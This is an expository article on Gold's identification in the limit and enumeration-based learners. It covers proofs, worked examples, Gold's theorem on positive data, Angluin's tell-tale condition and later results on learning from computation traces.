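# Identification in the limit and learning by enumeration: the guarantee, its computational cost, and gradient descent as the alternative

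## The problem of learning a concept from examples

Identification in the limit is a mathematical model of learning from examples. E. Mark Gold introduced it in "Language identification in the limit", a 1964 RAND Corporation memorandum that he published as a journal article under the same title in 1967. In the model, a learner receives an endless stream of examples of an unknown set and guesses after each one what the set is. The learner succeeds if, after finitely many wrong guesses, it settles on a correct one and never changes it. For many collections of sets, a simple learner can do this by going down a list of candidates and guessing the first one that fits the data so far. However, the list is usually far too long to search. Most machine learning today instead uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's numerical parameters in the direction that most reduces its error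 on the data. Gradient descent can handle problems far too large for a list search, but it does not guarantee success in Gold's sense.

Gold wanted a "precise model for the intuitive notion 'able to speak a language'" so that he could study in theory how a machine could acquire that ability (quoted in Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007, *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*). Speakers cannot write down all the rules of their own language, so a machine would have to learn it from examples. Gold was partly motivated by how children learn to speak, but he knew his model was unrealistic and found its languages "too simple to do anything with" (quoted in Johnson, 2004, *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*).

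Gold worked out a more general meaning of "in the limit" in a 1965 article on limiting recursion. An ordinary algorithm gives its answer and stops. Gold considered algorithms that never stop and instead put out an endless sequence of guesses. Such an algorithm solves a problem in the limit if, from some point on, all its guesses are the same and correct. Some problems that no ordinary algorithm can solve are solvable in this weaker sense, including the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever finish. The algorithm runs the program one step at a time, guessing "no" after each step until the program finishes and "yes" from then on. The guess changes at most once and always ends up right. But somebody who has seen a million guesses of "no" still can't tell whether "no" is the final answer, and this difficulty occurs throughout the theory of learning in the limit.

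The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* traces a non-statistical tradition of learning theory to Gold's 1967 article and to work the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. According to Shafer's *Language Identification in the Limit* (2021), Gold's definition was a popular formal model of learning until the 1980s, when Leslie Valiant proposed probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. PAC learning requires only that the learner have a small error, with high probability, on random data.

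### Concepts, hypotheses and data

The *concept* is the set that the learner has to find. A concept whose members are strings of symbols from a fixed finite alphabet is called a *language*, whether or not the strings have any grammar or meaning. Over the alphabet {a, b}, the set {ab, ba} is a language, and so is the infinite set of all strings that begin with *a*. Limiting the members to strings is less restrictive than it looks because, as Johnson points out, a string can also encode the structure of a sentence, its meaning or the circumstances in which somebody said it.

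The learner starts with a *class*, the collection of languages that contains the unknown one, and a system of *hypotheses*, which are finite descriptions of languages. It needs finite descriptions because most interesting languages are infinite and can't be written out in full. A hypothesis might be a program that decides whether any given string belongs to the language, or one that only prints the members one after another. Gold allowed both kinds. A program that decides membership can be turned into one that prints the members by testing every string in turn and printing those that pass. The reverse does not hold in general, because a string that has not been printed yet may still be printed later.

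Gold also considered two kinds of data. *Positive examples*, which he called a text, form an infinite sequence that contains every member of the language and nothing else, so the data has no noise. Members can appear in any order and can repeat, and some must repeat if the language is finite. *Labelled examples*, which Gold called an informant, form an infinite sequence that contains every string over the alphabet, each marked as in or out of the language. A learner that works on positive examples also works on labelled ones, since it can ignore every string marked "out".

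Gold distinguished three varieties of each kind of data, and Johnson sets out how much the differences matter. They don't matter for labelled data. In one variety the learner chooses which string to ask about, but a learner that can't choose can wait until the stream reaches that string. For positive data, the differences matter in one case. Suppose that a primitive recursive program (one in which the length of every loop is fixed before the loop starts) generates the stream, and that the learner may answer with a program that prints the language. Then a single learner can identify every language that any program can print, because it can search for the program that generates the stream, and that program is itself a correct answer. This method fails without some such restriction on the source of the stream, and the usual version of the model has none, so a text may come in any order.

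Shafer shows that the model covers functions as well as strings, if one treats a function f as the set of all pairs (x, f(x)). Labelled examples then become a special case of positive examples, because a string and its label form a pair in such a set.

### Finite automata and regular languages

Much of the work on learning languages uses a simple kind of hypothesis, the deterministic finite automaton (DFA). This is a machine with finitely many states, one of which is the start state. It reads a string one symbol at a time, and the current state and the symbol determine the next state. If the machine is in an accepting state when the string ends, it accepts the string; otherwise it rejects it. The machine below has two states and accepts exactly the strings with an even number of *b*'s.

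| State | Next state on *a* | Next state on *b* | Accepting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | Even | Odd | yes |
| Odd | Odd | Even | no |

On *abba* the machine goes from Even to Even, Odd, Even and Even, and accepts. On *ab* it ends in Odd and rejects. The languages that such machines accept are the *regular languages*. They include every finite language and many infinite ones. A machine's only memory is its states, so no finite automaton accepts exactly the strings made of some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s. It would have to count the *a*'s, and the count can exceed any fixed number of states. Different automata can accept the same language, so one concept usually has many correct hypotheses.

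### Gold's definition

Fix a class, and a system of hypotheses that has at least one correct description for every language in the class. A learner is a computable procedure M that takes any finite list of examples and returns a hypothesis. Now choose a language L from the class and a text t(1), t(2), t(3), … for L, without showing the learner either of them. The process then runs as follows:

1. The first example t(1) arrives, and the learner guesses M(t(1)).
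2. The second example t(2) arrives, and the learner guesses M(t(1), t(2)).
3. The process continues in this way for ever, with one new example and one guess at each step.

The learner identifies L on this text if, after some step N, its guess never changes and correctly describes L. To identify L, the learner has to succeed on every text for L, whatever the order of its examples. To identify the class, the same learner has to identify every language in it. The class is *identifiable in the limit* if some learner identifies it. The definition for labelled examples is the same, with labelled streams in place of texts.

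The learner is chosen first and must work for whatever language and stream are chosen next. The step N is chosen last, so it can differ for each language and each ordering of the examples.

A small class shows the process at work. It has four languages over {a, b}, all of them regular:

- Only-a: strings without any *b*
- Both-even: strings with an even number of *a*'s and an even number of *b*'s
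- Even-b: strings with an even number of *b*'s
- All: every string

The learner in this session guesses the first language in the order just given that contains every string seen so far. Gold called this strategy identification by enumeration. The unknown language is Even-b, and the data are positive examples.

| Step | String | Languages that still fit | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *aa* | Only-a, Both-even, Even-b, All | Only-a |
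| 2 | *abba* | Both-even, Even-b, All | Both-even |
| 3 | *bb* | Both-even, Even-b, All | Both-even |
| 4 | *a* | Even-b, All | Even-b |
| 5 | *babaa* | Even-b, All | Even-b |
| 6 | *aa* | Even-b, All | Even-b |

The learner guesses wrong three times and makes two *mind changes*, steps at which it replaces its hypothesis. Its guess is correct from step 4 on, because no member of Even-b can conflict with the guess Even-b. The same learner succeeds on the other three languages. If the language is All, for instance, a string such as *b* must eventually arrive, and it rules out every other language at once.

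### What the definition leaves out

At step 6 the learner in the table has the correct answer but cannot know that it is correct. All fits the data and always will, because every string belongs to it. As far as the learner can tell, the string *b* could arrive at step 1,000 and overturn the guess. Nobody ever confirms a guess in Gold's model. Shafer compares the learner to scientists, who can find a hypothesis that agrees with every observation but never get confirmation that it is true. Lange and colleagues state formally that it is in general undecidable whether the learner has reached its final hypothesis.

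*Finite identification* is a stricter criterion, under which the learner must announce its success. The *Formal Learning Theory Kernel*, a set of formal definitions, has the learner output a question mark, meaning "no guess yet", until it names a single hypothesis, which must be correct and final. The class of four languages cannot be finitely identified from positive examples. The learner could safely announce All after seeing *b*, but it could never announce Even-b. With labelled examples, it could announce Even-b once *abba* and *a* have arrived marked "in" and *b* has arrived marked "out", because no other candidate is left.

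Labelling each string as in or out of the language doesn't always help the learner. For example, a learner can identify the class of all finite languages in the limit from positive examples alone, by guessing exactly the set of strings it has seen. After finitely many steps every member has appeared, and the guess stops growing. But the learner can never be certain that its guess is correct, even with labels, because after any finite number of labelled strings, a longer string it hasn't seen might also belong to the language.

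Even a learner that can announce its answer may take arbitrarily long to do so. *Fixed-time identification* therefore requires the learner to be correct by a deadline set in advance. Very few classes allow this, and Johnson gives a short proof of why. Suppose two different languages have some strings in common and the deadline is step n. The first n places of the stream can be filled with shared strings. Whichever of the two languages the learner names at step n, the stream can then continue as a text for the other one, so the learner misses the deadline. The argument works for every learner and every n.

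An example of Shafer's shows how the three standards differ. Each language in the class contains all the positive whole numbers except one. From positive examples, a learner can identify this class in the limit by always guessing that the missing number is the smallest one it has not yet seen. It can never announce a final answer, because infinitely many numbers are still unseen at every step. From labelled examples, it can announce the answer once it sees the one number marked "out". There is still no deadline, because that number can appear arbitrarily late.

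Johnson urges care in applying Gold's results to children, and one main reason is that Gold's learner has no deadline. A child learns its language within a few years, after roughly 4.3 million sentences by one estimate he cites, and in normal surroundings, where nobody arranges the sentences to mislead. Gold's learner has unlimited time but must succeed however the sentences are arranged. It must also get the language exactly right, while the child may end up with one that is merely close to its parents'. Success by one standard therefore does not imply success by the other. This seems right, and it also means that a proof that no learner can identify some class of languages in the limit does not show that children could not learn those languages under ordinary conditions.

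Under this definition, a single language is always learnable. A learner that ignores the data and guesses Even-b every time identifies Even-b. It has learned nothing in the ordinary sense, but only its guesses count, not the reasons for them. Learnability becomes an interesting question only when one learner has to handle a whole class of languages. People have often missed this. Jeffrey Elman and colleagues wrote in 1996 that, according to Gold, sentences with relative clauses have the sort of structure that may make a language unlearnable. Johnson replies that the notion is not even defined for one language, and that the complexity of the individual languages is irrelevant. An infinite class in which no two languages share a string is trivial to learn, however complex each language is, because the first example identifies the language. A class is hard to learn because of how its languages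 overlap and contain one another, and Gold proved that some classes that look quite simple are impossible to identify from positive examples.

The definition also leaves out how often an example occurs. In Shafer's illustration, Bob eats at a cafeteria that serves pasta, soup and salad, but never takes the salad. After a few months, a colleague would reasonably conclude that he doesn't eat salad. In Gold's model, a million orders each of pasta and soup provide no more information than one of each.

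Finally, Gold set no limit on resources. The learner may compute for any length of time between examples, and it may need any number of them. It must also have enough memory to process arbitrarily long initial stretches of the stream, a requirement Lange and colleagues call "somewhat unrealistic."

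## Building a learner that enumerates hypotheses

In the four-language example, the learner went down a list and guessed the first language that fitted the data. With labelled examples, this strategy identifies any class whose concepts fit on one suitable list. It is easy to program and prove correct. Most of the difficulty is in finding a suitable list, and some classes have none. The class of all computable functions is one of these, and Gold proved that no other strategy can identify it either.

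### The procedure and its proof

The list is usually infinite, so the learner does not store it. Instead it has a program that produces the hypothesis at any given position. It then runs as follows:

1. Make the first hypothesis on the list the current one.
2. Receive the next labelled example and store it.
3. Compute the label that the current hypothesis gives to the new example. If the label is right, keep the hypothesis and output it as the guess.
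4. If the label is wrong, go down the list from the current position to the next hypothesis that gives the right label to every stored example. Make it the current hypothesis and output it.
5. Return to step 2.

In step 3, the learner checks only the new example, because its current hypothesis already fits the older ones. In step 4, it has to check every example seen so far, because it has not yet tested the hypotheses further down the list. It never needs to go back up the list, because later examples cannot make a refuted hypothesis correct.

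To prove that the learner identifies the class, take any target concept in it, and let i be the position of the first correct hypothesis for that concept. Every hypothesis before position i gives the wrong label to at least one string. The stream contains every string, so it eventually includes an example that refutes each of these hypotheses. There are only i − 1 of them, so all are refuted after finitely many examples. No example can refute the hypothesis at position i, so the learner guesses it from then on. The argument does not depend on the order of the examples, so it holds for every labelled stream.

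The learner only moves down the list and never passes position i, so it makes at most i − 1 mind changes, and it can make exactly that many. Suppose concept k consists of all whole numbers from k upwards, and the target is concept 100. If the data begin with 100 marked "in", followed by 1, 2, 3 and so on marked "out", each new number refutes one more concept and the learner makes 99 mind changes. If 99 comes second instead, it refutes the first 99 concepts together, and the learner changes its mind once.

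The proof assumes that every label is correct and that the target is on the list. A single wrong label can refute the correct hypothesis, and the learner will then never return to it. If the target isn't on the list, the search in step 4 may never end. *Learning Recursive Functions* (Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) avoids the endless search by alternating the entries of the list with those of a second list, which contains every function that is 0 from some point on. For sets, this means every finite set. Every finite collection of labelled examples has a finite set that fits it, so the search always ends. The learner still has no guarantee of success on a target that is on neither list.

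### An example with multiples

Let concept k be the set of all multiples of k, and list the concepts in the order 1, 2, 3 and so on. The target is concept 6, the multiples of 6.

| Step | Example | Concepts that still fit | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 in | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 12 | 1 |
| 2 | 7 out | 2, 3, 4, 6, 12 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 out | 3, 6, 12 | 3 |
| 4 | 9 out | 6, 12 | 6 |

At step 4 the learner rejects concept 3 because 9 is marked "out" but is a multiple of 3. It skips concept 4 because 8 is marked "out" but is a multiple of 4, and concept 5 because 12 is marked "in" but is not a multiple of 5. It has made three mind changes, and the bound is five.

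The guess is now correct, but the four examples don't prove it, because the multiples of 12 fit them too. If the target were concept 12, the learner would have made the same guesses so far, and it would drop concept 6 only after receiving a number such as 6 or 18 marked "out".

In this class, more data can rule out every candidate but one. The first example leaves only the divisors of 12, so once 6 arrives marked "in", only concept 6 remains. The learner does not detect this, because it searches no further down the list than it has to. One could add a check for a single remaining candidate, but it would not help with a class such as the finite languages, where some other candidate always remains.

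This learner needs the labels. If the data contained only positive examples, they would all be multiples of 6 and therefore also multiples of 1, so the learner would guess concept 1 forever.

### Making fewer mistakes

Suppose that the learner has to predict each label before seeing it. If the target is at position n, a learner that uses the first hypothesis that fits can make about n wrong predictions. Zeugmann and Zilles describe a much better method for avoiding mistakes, invented by Janis Barzdin and Rusins Freivalds and now usually called the halving algorithm.

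The learner takes a block of hypotheses from the list, discards those that conflict with the data, and predicts whichever label the majority of the rest give. If the prediction is wrong, at least half of the remaining hypotheses were wrong too, and the learner discards them. When nothing is left in the block, the learner moves on to the next one. The blocks grow very fast, with one ending at position 65,536 and the next at about 4.3 billion. As a result, the learner makes at most 4 log₂ n wrong predictions when the target is at position n in the list. For a target at position one million, this is about 80, compared with up to about a million for the simpler method.

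A modified version reduces the number of mind changes to the same order. Its hypotheses must come from a general programming language, because the original list may not contain the programs it needs. Neither version saves computation, since the learner has to evaluate every remaining hypothesis in the block before each prediction.

### What may go on the list

The learner must be able to compute the label that any hypothesis gives to any string. This requires a single program that takes a position i and a string s, always stops, and correctly determines whether s belongs to the concept at position i. Shafer calls a list with such a program a computable indexing. A separate decision program for each concept is not enough, because the learner has to find and run the right one for every position.

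Apart from this, the list may contain concepts outside the class and the same concept many times. Such entries only push the target further down the list.

The regular languages qualify because one can list all finite automata in order of their number of states, and running an automaton on a string takes one step per symbol. Lange and colleagues point out that the context-free languages qualify too. These are the languages of grammars whose rules each replace a single symbol, regardless of the symbols around it. They include some languages that are not regular, such as the set of strings with some number of *a*'s followed by the same number of *b*'s.

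The procedure also works for functions, with pairs (x, f(x)) as the examples. Each hypothesis is then a program, and the learner checks whether it outputs f(x) when given x. Zeugmann and Zilles note that the primitive recursive functions, whose programs always stop, can be put on a suitable list.

The polynomial-time functions also qualify. A function belongs to this class if some program computes it in a number of steps that is at most a polynomial, such as 5n³, in the length n of the input. No algorithm can tell in general whether a given program is this fast, so the learner lists pairs (p, c), where p is any program and c is any whole number. Each pair stands for a procedure that runs p for at most c·nᶜ + c steps and outputs 0 if p has not finished by then, so every pair gives an answer on every input. The list contains every polynomial-time function, paired with a large enough c, and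 no other functions.

Zeugmann and Zilles use a similar cut-off to prove a theorem of Barzdin and Freivalds. By this theorem, a class of functions fits on a suitable list if and only if there is one computable time limit within which each function in the class can be computed on all but finitely many inputs. For the polynomial-time functions, 2ⁿ steps is such a limit, since 2ⁿ eventually exceeds every polynomial.

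### Why no learner covers all computable functions

A list of every program would include the target, but some programs never stop on some inputs. Suppose the learner has found a program that fits all the earlier data but is still running on the newest example. The program may be correct but slow, or it may be in an endless loop. Zeugmann and Zilles explain that the learner should wait in the first case and move on in the second, but it cannot tell which case it is in because the halting problem is undecidable.

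The list would therefore have to contain only programs that stop on every input. Such programs compute the *total computable functions*. No list f₁, f₂, f₃, … of total computable functions can include them all if a single program computes fᵢ(x) for every i and x. Suppose such a list did include them all, and define g(x) = fₓ(x) + 1. This function is total and computable, so it must be on the list, say at position j. But then g(j) equals both fⱼ(j) and fⱼ(j) + 1, which is impossible. This is called a *diagonal argument* because g differs from the first function at input 1, from the second at input 2, and so on.

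The argument rules out only the enumeration learner for this class, and some classes that fit on no suitable list are still easy to learn. Call a function self-describing if its value at 0 is the code number of a program that computes the whole function. A learner can wait for the value at 0 and then output that number as its hypothesis forever. But no suitable list contains all the self-describing functions. Every total computable function appears as the later values of some self-describing function, so deleting the first value from each entry on such a list would give a list of all total computable functions, which cannot exist.

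On data from outside its class, this learner may output a program that never stops. Zeugmann and Zilles prove that a learner that outputs only programs that stop on every input, whatever data it receives, can identify only classes that fit on a suitable list. The learner's guesses on all possible finite sets of data form such a list. Enumeration can therefore identify every class that a learner of this kind can.

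Gold's Theorem I.5 covers every learner, with or without this safeguard. Papazov and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, state it as follows: no algorithm learns the class of computable functions in the limit from inputs and outputs. Gold's proof is another diagonal argument, which forces any given learner to change its mind infinitely often. One version of it needs only functions with the values 0 and 1. Suppose that a learner M identifies all of these, and construct a function f as follows, giving its values to M in order:

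1. Set f(0) = 0 and note M's guess.
2. Try adding 0, then 1, then 00, then 11, then 000, and so on to the values fixed so far. Stop as soon as one of these additions makes M's guess differ from the guess it made before the addition.
3. Keep that addition as the next values of f, and return to step 2.

The search in step 2 always ends. The values fixed so far, followed by zeros for ever, form one computable function, and the same values followed by ones for ever form another. M's current guess is wrong for at least one of them. Since M identifies both, it must eventually change that guess when given a function for which it is wrong. So f has a value at every input. The three steps are a program that computes f, so f is one of the functions that M should identify. But M changes its guess infinitely often on f, so it does not identify f.

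The function f depends on M. No single computable function defeats every learner, because a learner that always outputs a program for f identifies f. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (Svozil, 2026) gives an example from finance by constructing, for any fixed trading program, a price path that moves against every position the program takes. In one case, the price starts at 100 and moves by 10 percent at each step, and the program holds one share, then bets against one share, then stays out. The prices are then 100, 90, 99 and 108.9, and the program loses 19. Another program could profit from the same prices, but it has its own losing path.

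Prediction has a similar limit. For any predictor that gives an answer on every input, Kötzing (2012), in *Limits of Computational Learning*, constructs a function whose next value is always the predictor's answer plus one, so the predictor is wrong every time. The function is also self-describing, meaning that its value at 0 is a program that computes it. Therefore no predictor that answers on every input can predict all the self-describing functions. A predictor that may run forever on other data can predict them, by reading the program at 0 and running it.

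Theorem I.5 also matters for combining two learners. If each class has a suitable list, a learner can identify both classes by using a merged list that takes entries from each in turn. But Zeugmann and Zilles show that two learnable classes cannot always be combined. The functions that are 0 from some point on are learnable, and so are the self-describing functions, but no single learner identifies both classes.

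### Adding information about running time

In Theorem I.5 the data consist only of inputs and outputs. Papazov and Flammarion argue that learners in the real world usually have more information than this. For example, a pupil learning to solve equations sees the teacher's working on the blackboard as well as the answer. Papazov and Flammarion therefore study learning from examples that also include some information about the computation. In their model the inputs may be drawn from any subset of the possible inputs, and the learner has to be right only on that subset. This also allows functions that are undefined on some inputs, since the learner never sees those inputs.

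They begin with inputs and outputs alone, and show that it is enough to know roughly what kind of time limit the target obeys. The limit can have an unknown constant in it, as "polynomial time" does. Their hypotheses are Turing machines, idealised computers with finitely many states and an unlimited tape, in order of their number of states. For polynomial time, the learner does the following after each example:

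1. Set a counter C to 1.
2. Run each of the first C machines on every input seen so far, for at most C·nᶜ steps on an input of length n, with the exponent c equal to C.
3. If any of these machines gives all the right outputs in time, guess the first one that does. Otherwise add 1 to C and return to step 2.

The counter raises the number of machines and the time limit together, so the learner never waits for a machine that will not stop. For each value of C there are only finitely many machines to test, and further data will eventually rule out any that is wrong or too slow. Once C is large enough to include a correct machine and the time it needs, that machine passes every test. The counter therefore stops changing at some point, and the guess settles on a correct machine. The same method works for any computable family of time limits, and it covers the complexity classes P (polynomial time),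 NP (problems whose solutions one can check in polynomial time) and EXP (exponential time).

Papazov and Flammarion then add to each example a rough upper bound on how long the computation took. The bound may be off by a constant factor unknown to the learner, as long as the factor is the same for every input. In their illustration, a robot types an input into a terminal and measures the seconds until the output appears. If the computer behind the terminal runs at a steady speed, the measured time is a suitable bound. The learner uses the same counter as before and allows each machine C times the bound. With this information, a single learner identifies every computable function, including those undefined on some inputs.

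This does not contradict Theorem I.5, because the construction in its proof fails here. That construction tries simple continuations, such as endless zeros, which a fast program can compute and which therefore come with small time bounds. The function it finally produces takes much longer to compute, because computing it includes running the learner, so the bounds in the data would be false for that function. The result also goes beyond the theorem of Barzdin and Freivalds, since each target here comes with its own time limit, whereas in their theorem a single limit must hold for the whole class.

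The proof needs no further assumption for targets computed by Turing machines. To cover targets produced by any physical device, Papazov and Flammarion assume a version of the *extended Church–Turing thesis*, which holds that a Turing machine can simulate any such device with limited slowdown.

These results concern what is possible in principle. The number of Turing machines with n states grows faster than exponentially in n, so the learner may have to go through an enormous number of wrong machines. Papazov and Flammarion point out that a "cheap trick" still lets it produce each guess in time polynomial in the amount of data seen so far. When the time runs out, the learner outputs the first machine it has not yet ruled out. The time limit grows with the data, so the learner still eventually gets through the wrong machines, although some of its guesses before then conflict with examples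 it has already seen. A polynomial limit on the time per guess is therefore a weak requirement, because the learner can meet it by postponing its work.

### How much data the learner needs

A better test of efficiency is how much well-chosen data the learner needs. A *characteristic sample* for a target machine is a finite set of examples that makes the learner return a correct hypothesis, even if more correct examples are added. Papazov and Flammarion prove that no polynomial or other computable function of the machine's size can bound the total length of such a sample. This is true even if every target machine runs in linear time, meaning that its number of steps is at most proportional to the length of its input.

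It is also true if the learner sees much more than inputs, outputs and time bounds. In their most generous setting, the learner sees each symbol the machine reads on its tape, the symbol it writes in its place, and the direction it moves. Only the machine's internal states remain hidden.

The proof reduces the halting problem to the problem of bounding the samples. For any program T and input w, it constructs two machines, Y and N. On an input of length n, both run T on w for n steps. If T stops within those n steps, Y outputs 1 and N outputs 0. Otherwise, both stop immediately, having behaved identically. Both machines run in linear time.

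If T stops on w after a million steps, Y and N compute different functions but give the same output on every input shorter than a million symbols. At least one of their two characteristic samples must contain an input on which they differ. Otherwise the learner could receive both samples together as data from either machine, and it would have to return a hypothesis that is correct for both. It follows that no computable function can bound the total length of the samples. If one did, we could compute the bound for Y and N, run both machines on all inputs up to that length, and check whether they differ. This would tell us whether T stops on w, which no algorithm can decide for every T and w.

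The theorem concerns the total length of the examples, not their number. One long input is enough to tell Y and N apart. Papazov and Flammarion suggest that the number of examples may be the fairer measure, since it seems unreasonable to penalize the learner for a difference that appears only on long inputs. It is an open question whether a polynomial-time learner could succeed with a polynomial number of examples, even when it is given full traces.

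Traces simplify the learning problem in one respect. A Turing machine's states and rules form a finite-state transducer, which is a finite automaton that produces an output at every step. Its input is the symbol the machine reads, and its output is the symbol the machine writes together with its move. Learning any computable function from traces therefore reduces to learning a transducer, which enumeration can also do. Gold showed in 1978 that transducers have characteristic samples of polynomial total length when every input sequence can occur in the data. In a trace, only the input sequences that the machine itself produces can occur, so Gold's guarantee does not apply.

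Papazov and Flammarion propose a faster alternative to enumeration, which arranges the traces in a tree and repeatedly merges the two states whose recorded behaviour overlaps most without conflict. A simple implementation takes time proportional to the fourth power of the number of states in the tree. They prove that the method does not identify every transducer, but conjecture that it succeeds for many natural orders of the data.

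They also prove that for every total computable function, there is some Turing machine from whose traces the method learns the function, using at most one example per transition of the machine. They design this machine to write a different symbol on the tape for each of its transitions, so its traces reveal almost everything about its internal states. A learner that sees only the traces of an ordinary machine for the same function doesn't have this extra information.

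## Deciding whether positive examples are enough

The correctness proof for the enumeration learner relies on labelled examples, because each wrong hypothesis must be refuted by some example. A positive example refutes only the hypotheses that leave it out, so it can't refute one that contains the whole target concept and more. This is why the learner for the multiples of 6 never gets past concept 1, the set of all positive whole numbers, when it sees only positive examples.

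With only positive examples, the enumeration learner succeeds only if no hypothesis earlier on the list is a proper superset of the target (a set with all the target's members and at least one more). The list Only-a, Both-even, Even-b, All met this condition because the smaller languages came first. No ordering of the multiples concepts can meet it, because the multiples of 2, 4, 8 and so on all lie inside concept 1. Infinitely many concepts would therefore have to come before concept 1, but an item on a list has only finitely many items before it.

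A different learner succeeds on this class by guessing the greatest common divisor of the numbers seen so far, which for 12 and 18 is 6. The guess can only get smaller, so it changes finitely many times. If the target is concept k, every example is a multiple of k and k eventually appears, so the final guess is k. The enumeration learner's failure therefore doesn't show that positive examples are insufficient. For some classes, though, no learner succeeds from positive examples alone.

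### Gold's theorem

Gold proved in 1967 that no learner can identify a class from positive examples if the class contains every finite language and at least one infinite language. Suppose that a learner M identifies such a class, and let s₁, s₂, s₃, … be the members of the infinite language L. An adversary watches M's guesses and chooses the examples as follows:

1. Present s₁ again and again until M guesses {s₁}.
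2. Present s₂ again and again until M guesses {s₁, s₂}.
3. Continue in the same way with s₃, s₄ and every later member of L.

Each stage must end. If the adversary stayed in stage 2 forever, for example, the stream would be a text for {s₁, s₂}. That language is in the class, so M would eventually guess it, ending the stage. The complete stream contains every member of L and nothing else, so it is a text for L. But M changes its guess at every stage and never settles on L, which contradicts the assumption.

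A learner that guesses L after seeing some finite set of strings is wrong whenever that set is the whole language, and a learner that never guesses L is wrong when the language is L. Restricting the streams to computable ones would not help, because the adversary's stream is computable whenever M is.

The regular languages include every finite language and many infinite ones, so by Gold's theorem no learner can identify them from positive examples alone. The same is true of the context-free languages and any other class that contains the regular languages, because a learner for the larger class would also identify the smaller one. The enumeration learner can identify both the regular and the context-free languages if its examples are labelled. The class of finite languages can be identified from positive examples, but adding any infinite language to it makes this impossible.

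The argument also works without finite languages. Johnson states it for any class that contains an infinite chain of languages, each a proper subset of the next, together with the union of the chain. For example, the chain might consist of the strings with at most one *b*, those with at most two, and so on, and its union is the language of all strings. All these languages are infinite and regular. Johnson also points out that the argument is purely combinatorial, so it applies even to learners that no computer could run.

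Some classes without such a chain fail too. A learner can identify the class in which each language contains all positive whole numbers except one, but no learner can if we add the set of all positive whole numbers to the class. An adversary can defeat any learner by holding back 1 and presenting the other numbers in order until the learner guesses that only 1 is missing. The adversary then presents 1, holds back the smallest number it has not yet presented, and repeats the process. If the learner never makes one of these guesses, the adversary presents every number except the one it is holding back, and the learner fails on that language. Otherwise every number eventually appears, and the learner has wrongly guessed infinitely many times that a number was missing. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) uses a similar adversary for the integers.

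### Angluin's tell-tale condition

In 1980 Dana Angluin found the property that separates the identifiable classes from the others. A *tell-tale* for a language L is a finite subset T of L such that no language in the class both contains T and is a proper subset of L. Once all of T has appeared, the learner can safely guess L. If the target is not L, it must have a member outside L, and that member will eventually appear and refute the guess.

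| Class | Language | Tell-tale |
|---|---|---|
| Finite languages | Any of them | The language itself |
| Multiples | Multiples of k | {k} |
| All positive whole numbers except one | Any of them | Any of its finite subsets |
| Finite languages and one infinite language L | L | None |
| All positive whole numbers except one, and the full set | The full set | None |

The set {k} is a tell-tale because any concept that contains k also contains every multiple of k. In the fourth row, every finite subset of L is itself a language in the class, so it cannot be a tell-tale for L. In the last row, every finite set of numbers leaves out some number i, so the language that lacks only i contains the set.

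Every language in an identifiable class must have a tell-tale. Lange and colleagues explain this with a result of Lenore and Manuel Blum. Suppose a learner M identifies every language in the class, and let L be one of them. Then there is a finite sequence of members of L after which M guesses L and no further members of L can change its guess. Otherwise, an adversary could always find some members of L that made M change its guess. By presenting these, and adding the next member of L each time, it would produce a text for L on which M never settled. Now let T be the set of strings in the sequence, and suppose that some language L′ in the class contains T and is a proper subset of L. After the sequence, the adversary can continue with a text for L′. Every string in that text belongs to L, so M keeps guessing L and fails to identify L′. This contradicts the assumption that M identifies the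 whole class, so no such L′ exists and T is a tell-tale for L.

Conversely, if every language on a list has a tell-tale, some learner identifies them all, though perhaps not a computable one. A computable learner also needs a program that, given a language's position on the list, prints the members of a tell-tale for that language. The program doesn't have to indicate when it has printed the last one.

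In some classes, every language has a tell-tale but no such program exists. Lange and colleagues report that a computable learner can still reach a weaker goal on these classes. From some point on, all its guesses are correct, but it may keep switching between different descriptions of the same language.

### Angluin's learner

The learner that Angluin built from this condition still goes down a list, but it makes a second check before accepting a hypothesis. After n examples, it does the following:

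1. Run the tell-tale program for n steps on each of the first n hypotheses, and note the strings it prints for each.
2. Find the first of these hypotheses that contains every example seen so far and whose printed tell-tale strings have all appeared among the examples.
3. Guess that hypothesis. If there is none, output the first hypothesis on the list as a stopgap.

To see that it converges, let i be the position of the first correct hypothesis for the target L. Hypothesis i contains every example, and its tell-tale is a finite subset of L, so every element of the tell-tale eventually appears among the examples. From then on, hypothesis i passes both checks.

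Every earlier hypothesis eventually fails for good. If it leaves out some member of L, it fails once that member appears in the data. Otherwise it is a proper superset of L. Its tell-tale must then contain some string outside L, because if L contained the whole tell-tale, L could not be a proper subset of the hypothesis. The program eventually prints that string, which never appears in the data, so the hypothesis fails the second check from then on. Since there are only finitely many earlier hypotheses, the learner eventually settles on hypothesis i.

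The table below compares three learners on the multiples of 6. For Angluin's learner, the tell-tale of concept k is {k}. In this class, the learner can check every hypothesis up to the smallest number seen, since no later hypothesis fits that number.

| Step | Example | Plain enumeration | Angluin's learner | Greatest common divisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 18 | 1 | 1 (stopgap) | 6 |
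| 3 | 30 | 1 | 1 (stopgap) | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

At step 2 the concepts that fit are 1, 2, 3 and 6, but none of these four numbers has appeared, so Angluin's learner accepts none of the concepts until 6 arrives. A language can have many tell-tales, and the choice affects how quickly the learner reaches the right guess. The set {12, 18} is also a tell-tale for the multiples of 6, because every concept that contains both numbers contains all multiples of 6. If the program printed {12, 18} for concept 6, the learner would guess 6 at step 2.

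Sometimes the learner cannot avoid guessing too large a language along the way. Lange and colleagues call a learner *conservative* if it changes its guess only when an example contradicts it. A conservative learner that identifies a class never guesses a proper superset of the target, because no example from the target would contradict that guess. A conservative learner exists if the tell-tale program always stops after printing the last string, but may not exist otherwise.

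Their example uses the halting problem. For each program k, the class contains the infinite language of strings with k *a*'s followed by any number of *b*'s. If program k stops after s steps when given its own number as input, then for each m from 0 to s the class also contains the finite language of those strings with at most m *b*'s. An algorithm can print a tell-tale for the infinite language by printing the string of k *a*'s and then running program k on its own number. If program k stops after s steps, the algorithm also prints the string of k *a*'s followed by s + 1 *b*'s. If program k never stops, the first string is enough, but in general no algorithm can determine whether a second string is still to come.

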